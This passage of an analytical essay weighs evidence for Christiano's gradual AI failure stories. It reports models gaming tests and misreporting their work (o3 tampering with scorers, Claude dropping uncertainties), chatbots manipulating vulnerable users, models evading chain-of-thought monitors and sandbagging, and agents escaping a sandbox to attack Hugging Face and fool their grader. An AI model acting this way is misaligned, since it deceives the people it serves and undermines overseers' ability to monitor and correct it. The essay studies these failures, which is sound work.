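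Each round, honest work grows by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and the shortcut by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The odds of the shortcut start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of exp(0.3), or about 1.35, so after *n* rounds they are exp(0.3*n*)/99. They exceed 1 when *n* is greater than ln(99)/0.3, or about 15.3, so the shortcut is in the majority after 16 rounds.

| Round | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts that pass the test | Attempts that do the job |
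|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 50.1% | 33.3% |
| 16 | 55.1% | 73.1% | 18.0% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 0.5% |

To an engineer who watches only the pass rate, the model seems to improve slowly at first and then very quickly, but the share of attempts that do the task falls from the beginning.

Suppose engineers add hidden test cases that catch the shortcut 70% of the time. The shortcut then passes 30% of the time, less often than honest work, so its odds shrink by about 5% a round. Adding these cases before training starts keeps the shortcut from spreading. If engineers add them after round 16, honest work is back in the majority within 5 rounds, but the shortcut takes 96 rounds to fall back to 1%.

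A somewhat weaker improvement would only delay the problem. If the new cases caught the shortcut half the time, the shortcut would still pass more often than honest work and would reach a majority after 92 rounds. The 70% test also stops being good enough when the tasks get harder. If honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, a shortcut that passes 30% of the time reaches a majority in 46 rounds. So a developer who moves to harder tasks has to keep improving the test to prevent this.

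The example omits that honest attempts also get better with training. If they came to pass 90% of the time, the shortcut would have little advantage. Real training also adjusts a network's numbers instead of choosing from a list of strategies. But the basic point doesn't depend on these details, because a reward based only on passing cannot favour the honest attempt over the shortcut.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding reward hacks, to use both AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training datasets, and to adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the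 test.

### Narrow tasks and human text

Reasoning models may not fit the stories, because their rewards cover few kinds of work. Aidan McLaughlin called them the most exciting models since GPT-4, but complained that they did badly "on problems you should care about". He argued that reinforcement learning works where someone can build an environment and set an objective. OpenAI's tests gave this some support, since human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involve language.

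DeepSeek knew of no dependable rule for scoring an essay, and a learned judge becomes easier to exploit the longer training goes on. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024 and now covers R1, explains the order similarly. It treats reasoning skills as fragile at first, so learned preference rewards could be added safely only after rule-based training had established those skills.

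This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. By autumn 2026, models trained this way were producing new mathematics and doing some freelance jobs acceptably. They still do best where someone can check the result, which isn't possible for many of the goals in Christiano's first story, such as helping Bob think clearly about a candidate.

Reinforcement learning also starts from a model of human writing. Pachocki, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, regards modern AI as mostly one very large predictor, with reinforcement learning and other techniques bringing out what it can already do. DeepSeek explained its own success in a similar way. Its pretrained model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose from. These developers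 search among policies close to human writing, whereas the 2019 story imagines a search through all kinds of policies.

In the worked example, the 1% starting rate comes from pretraining, because a model that has read mostly honest programs will rarely try the shortcut at first. If the starting rate were a hundred times lower, at one attempt in 10,000, the shortcut would still reach a majority after 31 rounds instead of 16. The only strategies that reinforcement cannot strengthen are those the model never tries. Human text therefore seems to protect well against strange plans that nobody has described, but much less against ordinary cheating, which people have described many times.

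A commenter under Demski's post offered a better version of the argument, which is that moving a model far from its pretrained habits takes a lot of data, and the more ambitious the goal, the fewer examples exist. The commenter argued that mathematical proofs might eventually supply enough data, since a computer can check them, but most important real-world projects would not.

### Reading the reasoning

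The third objection is that people can read what a reasoning model writes while it works. Christiano's overseers see only results, but the developers of o1 could also see a model plan to cheat. OpenAI recognized this in 2024 and said it would not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or user preferences, because the model needed to be free to express its thoughts unaltered. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

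Demski doubted that the reasoning would stay informative. GPT-4 processed its own reasoning much as it processed anyone's text, whereas the training behind o1 rewards any pattern of words that leads to better answers, even if the words don't mean what they appear to mean. A commenter predicted four stages: models trained with a little human feedback, models with long reasoning that developers try to keep honest, models whose reasoning has turned into private jargon, and models that reason without words. The commenter expected each stage to be more capable and less safe than the last, and expected companies to move through them while giving reasons not to worry.

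Companies have differed on whether to score a model's reasoning during training. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward scored only R1's final answer, but its safety reward also scored the reasoning. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines say automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide things in it. OpenAI has acknowledged accidentally breaking its own rule in some training runs for models up to GPT-5.4. It found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are hard to measure.

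Under this policy, graders never see the reasoning, so they cannot reward good reasoning steps, which would be the most obvious way to supervise it. The developer has to train on actions and results instead. A company that wants to read a model's honest reasoning therefore depends even more on the kind of training Christiano worried about.

OpenAI has become less confident about readable reasoning within a year. In December 2025 it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to read, but it would use more computing power. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over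 their reasoning as reassuring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It reported that Astra was better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks, but concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment other than reading the chain of thought.

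Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might.

In November OpenAI explained some of the causes. Its researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some design changes make models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of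 how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. The findings also suggest that two of the objections conflict, since a better model of human text may need to write down less of its reasoning.

Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already warned that reading a model's reasoning is a promising but fragile safeguard that lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. Developers may be able to repair part of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer, without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. This training made reasoning more useful to monitors in three models, which the researchers had chosen because their reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI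 now checks, during training and again before release, how easy its models are to monitor, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Readable reasoning is still an advantage that the overseers in Christiano's 2019 story did not have, but it no longer looks as though people can count on keeping it.

### Rewards that take years

The least supported part of the premise is the claim that the measured tasks will keep getting longer until they include the goals society cares about. The stories describe systems that people select for raising profits, winning votes or improving reported life satisfaction, but R1's training rewards arrived within moments of the answer.

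The difficulty is partly time. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. A company could run the attempts within a step in parallel, but each step has to wait for the previous step's results. If each result took an hour to arrive, 10,400 steps would take more than a year, and if each took a year, they would take 10,400 years. DeepSeek had a mild form of this problem in ordinary software engineering, where scoring took so long that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning.

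Demski and a commenter argued over how far this limit protects people. The commenter thought that systems trained on goals lasting a year or more, with no feedback along the way, would need far too much training to matter, and that systems with more frequent feedback would dominate long before then. The commenter thought those systems might still gather resources, but only to finish the task in front of them. Demski had a less extreme case in mind. He thought o1 was a step from human feedback, where every answer gets a rating, towards chess, where only the final result counts. He worried about systems developing a chess-like skill at getting results in the real world.

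Developers have moved somewhat in that direction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring. The model was still working on tasks that someone had set, not on results that emerge across a society over years.

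Developers have ways to avoid waiting for long-term results. Christiano suggested in his discussion with Ngo that they could train on records of past plans, and a company could also reward early signs of success, such as this month's sales. But an early sign is itself a proxy, so rewarding it brings back the problem the stories begin with. Firms can also select by long-term results without training, for example by running two automated sales agents for a year and keeping the more profitable one. This is a very weak search, because if 1% of agents would use some harmful trick, there is only about a 2% chance that either of the two would. R1-Zero's training included millions of attempts.

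No developer seems to have published a training method that uses a long-run social outcome as its reward. Until one does, or until firms make such choices on a very large scale, the evidence from reasoning models supports the mechanism in Christiano's first story but not its application to long-run social outcomes.

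## Reward hacking and engagement optimization as claimed vindications

Since 2024, researchers have found language models cheating on tests, flattering users and inventing results, and some people think this confirms the gradual failure stories. A commenter made a similar claim before this evidence existed, asking under Christiano's 2019 post whether he was forecasting a catastrophe or describing current events, because civilization already seemed to have lost most of its ability to get anything it could not measure quickly.

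Newer versions of the claim draw on experiments and everyday use. When the forum LessWrong curated Ryan Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the notice said that his observations confirmed something like the conclusion of a classic argument. The argument holds that a grader cannot tell looking successful from being successful on tasks that are hard to check, and that because looking successful takes less work, training produces models that try to look successful. Writing for MIRI, Rogero (2026) made a similar case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, arguing that models exploit user ratings, benchmark scores and software tests in increasingly sophisticated ways.

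These are claims about the general idea behind Part I of Christiano's story. The story itself needs four things to happen:

1. A measure and the goal it stands for come apart.
2. Stronger optimization widens the gap.
3. People's corrections fall behind.
4. Society can no longer reverse the result.

Any company that has paid its salespeople according to a poorly chosen measure has seen that measure diverge from its goal. Only the later steps in gradual failure stories turn this problem into a catastrophe.

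### Cheating on programming tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some of the clearest evidence of a gap between measure and goal. It describes tests of how well AI agents write software and do AI research. In one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program. Its code instead found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time.

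An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's task sets. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. METR found the cases by examining suspiciously high scores and having another model flag suspicious runs, then reviewed them by hand. On an older model, each method missed cheating that the other caught, so the true rates may be much higher.

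METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks it reliably answered yes.) METR then added various instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
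| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A difference of ten points is only two runs, so the table doesn't show that any instruction helped. METR paid its human testers for high scores, yet it knew of only one who had cheated in this way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

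These results differ from the boat-racing program, which had no concept of a race. o3 could describe what its users wanted but still did something else, as Christiano had told Ngo to expect.

The same behaviour appears outside tests. Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for cases where models exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts to contain severe cases. A reader of Greenblatt's post quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and dropped some of the uncertainties he asked for because they looked too large.

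### Training on approval

Experiments that reward a model for people's approval are closer to Christiano's story than programming tests are, because the crude measures in his story shape the lives of voters and customers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from its users. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

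The chatbot started out with ordinary safety training and behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds of further training, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Larger models, from Google's Gemma-2 family, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of training.

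All the users were simulated, with tastes the researchers chose, and the researchers concede that one setting, in which users enjoy the harmful choice they make, is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often commercial assistants manipulate people. That depends on what companies reward and how their customers respond. Williams and colleagues say that some developers already retrain chatbots on users' reactions. Makers of companion apps have a commercial reason to reward long and frequent conversations, but that doesn't show what their models have learned.

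OpenAI has had two public cases of an assistant that learned to please in unwanted ways. In 2025 it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. In April 2026 it explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained newer models on those answers, which strengthened the habit. The habit was harmless, but it shows how a reward model meant to encourage a personality can also reward behavior nobody intended.

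Developers can also game approval ratings. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

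Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10, and the best score among 27 identical entries would be about 20 points too high on average.

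Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two scores were within the expected noise. It estimated the real advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected to a simulation in which testing ten versions added about 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues' paper partly supports this objection, since it also reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions. Both figures can be right only if the versions differ more in the first simulation.

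Their other experiment is better evidence of a proxy failure. They trained models on conversations from the site, and when these made up 70% of the training examples, the win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, although Singh and colleagues say its results correlate very closely with the site's.

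Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Another was Sayash Kapoor, who had argued alongside Narayanan that AI is a normal technology. People can therefore accept that companies game their scores without accepting the rest of Christiano's story.

### Whether more optimization widens the gap

Training a single model for longer often makes the gap wider. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot's behaviour became more extreme over successive rounds. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In that study, when human instructions conflicted with what the grader preferred, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

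Comparisons between models are less clear. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor found more cheating by more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also cheated more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except among Anthropic's Claude models, but they cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Another researcher found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions, which fits the worked example of the spreading shortcut.

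The methods have become more elaborate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an early case in which o1-preview had to speed up a model's training. After several failures, it copied the finished reference model and added random noise to make it look trained. By March 2026, according to Rogero, Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.6 working out which published test it was taking and searching the internet for the answers. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. In June, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

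A model may cheat more often than its predecessor and still be more useful, so more cheating does not by itself mean that people are worse off. None of these studies measures both the losses and the gains, so they leave Hanson's 2019 objection unanswered.

### Whether corrections keep up

Developers have commercial reasons to stop models from cheating, because customers dislike it. Models from several companies cheated anyway, which METR took as a sign that the problem might not be easy to solve. It warned against penalizing a model whenever a monitor detects cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR preferred to use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program and fix it.

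The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment shows the problem METR had in mind. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

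Targeted harm is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with those users. A standard test that includes no vulnerable users will not find the behaviour, however many questions it contains.

Cheating can also spoil the measurements people use to keep track of AI. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

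| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It noticed the cheating but could not get a good measurement by excluding it. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This is a small example of correction falling behind, though it affected an outside test, not a system that society depends on.

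METR nevertheless found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize could fairly ask what evidence would then reassure METR. METR says that testing a model before release cannot settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post and to block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR said none of its conclusions changed.

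Some corrections have worked, at least partly. Rogero says sources generally agree that tests which are harder to exploit reduce cheating. A reader of Greenblatt's post noted that Anthropic, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, claimed improvements in many of the behaviours he had described. Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, and LMArena (2025), as the site's operator was then called, began to log changes to its method publicly that September. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's initial response because it did not address companies' ability to publish only the best score from dozens of private versions. Arena kept its policy of publishing results only for models that the public can use. The correction of the leaderboard was slow and incomplete, but outsiders found the fault and got some of the rules changed.

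### An old fault and ordinary commerce

In all the cases above, people could still withdraw the model, rewrite the test or ignore the ranking, so none of these findings shows that society could not reverse the damage. In 2021 Christiano told AXRP that people would eventually be unable to undo their reliance on AI, both because they would have no other options and because the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

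A sceptic can accept every finding and still deny that it favours Christiano's story. Engineers have long dealt with gamed scores. Rogero himself cites a 2018 study of models that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. They weren't trained with reinforcement learning, and the remedy was better testing. Recommender systems maximized clicks and viewing time before chatbots existed, and newspapers and television stations competed for attention before that. A reader of Greenblatt's post observed that employees also exaggerate their successes and hide their mistakes, because impressing a manager helps them get promoted. The reader thought the fault might be easier to fix in AI, since changing a model is much cheaper than changing an organization.

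Invented numbers can illustrate the force of this objection. Suppose someone gives the full story a 20% chance of being true. They think models would game their scores with 99% probability if it is true, and with 95% probability if ordinary engineering can control such faults. Seeing models game their scores then raises the 20% only to about 20.7%. An observation three times as likely under the full story as under the alternative would raise it to about 43%. Cheating by models is therefore weak evidence for the full story. Much stronger evidence could come from developers repeatedly trying and failing to stop a harmful behaviour.

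Defenders can reply that Christiano never presented the gaming of measures as new, so he expected the resemblance to ordinary commerce, but then the resemblance isn't evidence for his forecast either. A better reply is that people's ability to check AI systems may not keep pace with what the systems can do. Rogero cites researchers on the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, who found that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents become too capable for the systems that verify their work.

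Another commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that delay would solve part of this problem. A strategic memo that nobody can judge today is much easier to judge in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed, and companies could train on those delayed results. But training on longer-term outcomes would also reward a model for influencing how things appear six months later, so whether delay helps depends on how hard the later evidence is to fake.

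### From gaming a score to seeking influence

A model can cheat on a test without seeking power or resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's post, who appears to work at an AI company, argued that current systems generally admit mistakes when asked and do not strategically undermine their training or audits. The commenter had thought models might soon begin to fake good behaviour during real training runs, and considered it good news that this had not become a substantial problem. Cotra and Wijk's finding about small unauthorized deployments is less reassuring, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the agents' ability and motive only plausible.

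*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* explains that researchers cannot yet tell whether a real model pursues reward for its own sake or scores well to protect some other goal, although the second would be much more worrying. The figures for cheating on tests are therefore consistent with influence-seeking but are not evidence for it.

Anthropic's experiment of November 2025 provides a more direct link. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Human feedback training removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had given the models information about the hacks beforehand and trained them on tasks they could exploit, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training. Sabotaging oversight also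 does not amount to acquiring resources, though a system that wanted to keep its influence would have reason to sabotage oversight.

The bad behaviour spread much less if the developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that it could hack while still following instructions. Rogero says that the reason for this is poorly understood and that the method has gaps. One possible explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions learns more generally to act against the people giving them. The wider misbehaviour would then come from how the model generalizes, whereas in Part II of Christiano's story it comes from a search that happens to find an influence-seeking policy.

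METR had suggested another connection a few months earlier. A model that respects its developers' wishes is unlikely to cheat, so it loses reward whenever cheating would score higher. A model with hidden goals might cheat to stop training from changing those goals. Flawed scoring would then favour the scheming model over the honest one. METR presented this as a risk and did not claim to have observed it. Cotra had made a similar argument about raters' mistakes in 2022.

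Another commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that such careless systems could ever take over, even if they had goals they shouldn't, arguing that no conspiracy of lazy minions who only pretend to work has succeeded. Someone replied that these models already try extremely hard on difficult tasks whose results are easy to check. In this view, the danger would come from far more capable systems running everything in a world that people barely understand, each of which would take control if it easily could.

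## Whether failures that are seen and corrected count against quiet failure

People have noticed cheating and flattery in language models, complained about them and, in many cases, got them fixed. To some critics, this suggests that AI failures will continue to be visible and correctable. Most of the gradual stories include a *quiet failure*, a harm that no one recognizes in time to reverse it. Before any such harm, these critics expect plenty of *warning shots*, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from.

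### The argument that correction will keep up

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument more than a year before ChatGPT, when he reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought that correction would be "a lot easier than the report presumes". He argued that society already consists of badly aligned agents that keep one another in check. Amazon, for example, has enormous power and goals of its own, yet laws and competitors more or less direct it towards what people want.

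He expected a misaligned system to appear in a world already full of other AI, including programs built to defend against hacking. Many different systems would all have to fail in similar ways from the start to deceive people together, and there would be many chances for one of them to reveal the deception. He also thought people were, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and cited the suspension of a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects. He could imagine a frightening incident, a successful shutdown, and then a moratorium while narrower AI helped to solve alignment.

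Carlsmith answered in the same document. He argued that competition among AI systems helps people only if people can still compete, since chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no single human rules the world. AI systems could also fail alike without conspiring, because if nobody knows how to align them, every developer will build misaligned ones. Carlsmith doubted, too, that people would reverse every seizure of power short of a takeover. An AI that copied itself onto the internet might become one more problem that the world lives with. The moratorium would require a system dangerous enough to make governments halt a profitable industry but too weak to take over, which he thought "might be a narrow band".

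Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he expected there to be more time. He gave such systems a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070, against Carlsmith's 65%, and expected people to have much more experience with AI by then. He later worked on alignment at OpenAI. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he still considered the problem solvable, but he expected very capable AI within years and warned that things could easily go wrong if progress suddenly accelerated.

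A more recent version of the argument appeared in a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment research blog. The post described an approach called Bumpers, in which developers look for signs of misalignment, repair what they find and repeat. The hypothesis is that developers are fairly likely to reach a point with no more warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds. If they keep failing in the same way, they are supposed to change plans.

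### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known example of a fast correction began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, and that users, AI experts and former executives objected.

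OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Besides flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

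OpenAI had several chances to catch this before release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and user feedback, and released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

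OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

The critics can fairly count this as a success, since OpenAI rolled the update back four days after release and published an explanation within the week. But the episode also resembles Part I of Christiano's 2019 story on a small scale, because the update did well on the measures and only people's impressions counted against it. The change was also abrupt, and since no release test measured sycophancy, the same shift would have been much harder to notice if it had been spread over five or six updates.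 One remedy in OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may well be a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it is still a stand-in for what is good for the user, and it takes longer to check.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave one another messages on a server that supplied software packages, used that server to get online, and broke into Hugging Face. The company's technical report and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) both acknowledge that people at OpenAI had anticipated parts of this.

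| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network, and staff traced this to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
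| 5 July | After heavy traffic from agents had crashed the server, staff found that someone had gained administrator access | They took the server offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own tests |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

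OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports from the company's conference talk how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, two weeks after staff decided not to stop a test. The company had the information throughout. According to OpenAI, the staff who responded on 27 June had traced the activity to a message board, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know that it mattered.

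It took longer still to find out why the agents had done it. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported the prevailing explanation, that they had been looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. After reading the transcripts, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of making contact, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

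Aschenbrenner had thought it especially hard for many AI systems to act together against people's wishes. These agents did so without an initial plan, but they are an imperfect test of his claim because they ran on only a few models from one company, not on rival systems with separate owners. Some agents behaved as he might have hoped. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But OpenAI discovered the attack through a security alert, not a warning from a dissenting agent.

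OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and did more in response than it had after the flattery. It quarantined the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

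This is less than the moratorium Aschenbrenner had imagined, but it is a real correction and a costly one for the company. The optimistic reading also has some technical support. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on these tests. If so, the tools were adequate and the company had failed to switch them on. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors with hindsight, so their performance on this attack is a weak guide to how they would do on an attack nobody has yet understood.

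Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about incidents in general. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, they say it isn't easy to tell whether alarming events will come, but they think people are clearly unprepared to make full use of them. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison.

### What a correction teaches

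Christiano's 2019 story already includes early failures that people notice and repair successfully for a while, and he explained how that success could leave them worse prepared for a large failure. Protection against a large failure may be expensive, so society might not pay for it without a clear warning. But if people deal promptly with every small failure, he wrote, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

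The Hugging Face attack fits this reasoning in an odd way. The public got a medium-sized warning because OpenAI had not dealt properly with the smaller ones. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and closed every route the agents were using, outsiders would probably have heard about little more than a fault in a package server. OpenAI would have been safer that month, but the rest of the industry would have had less reason to worry.

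In his 2023 talk, Christiano gave a second reason for caution, which is that correction may not teach an AI system to behave well. A system might do something strange and disable a server, and a person might notice and give it a low reward. Training could then produce a system that avoids strange behaviour, or one that makes sure nobody gives its strange behaviour a low reward. Either would have avoided the low reward, and he thought it "very unclear" which one training would produce.

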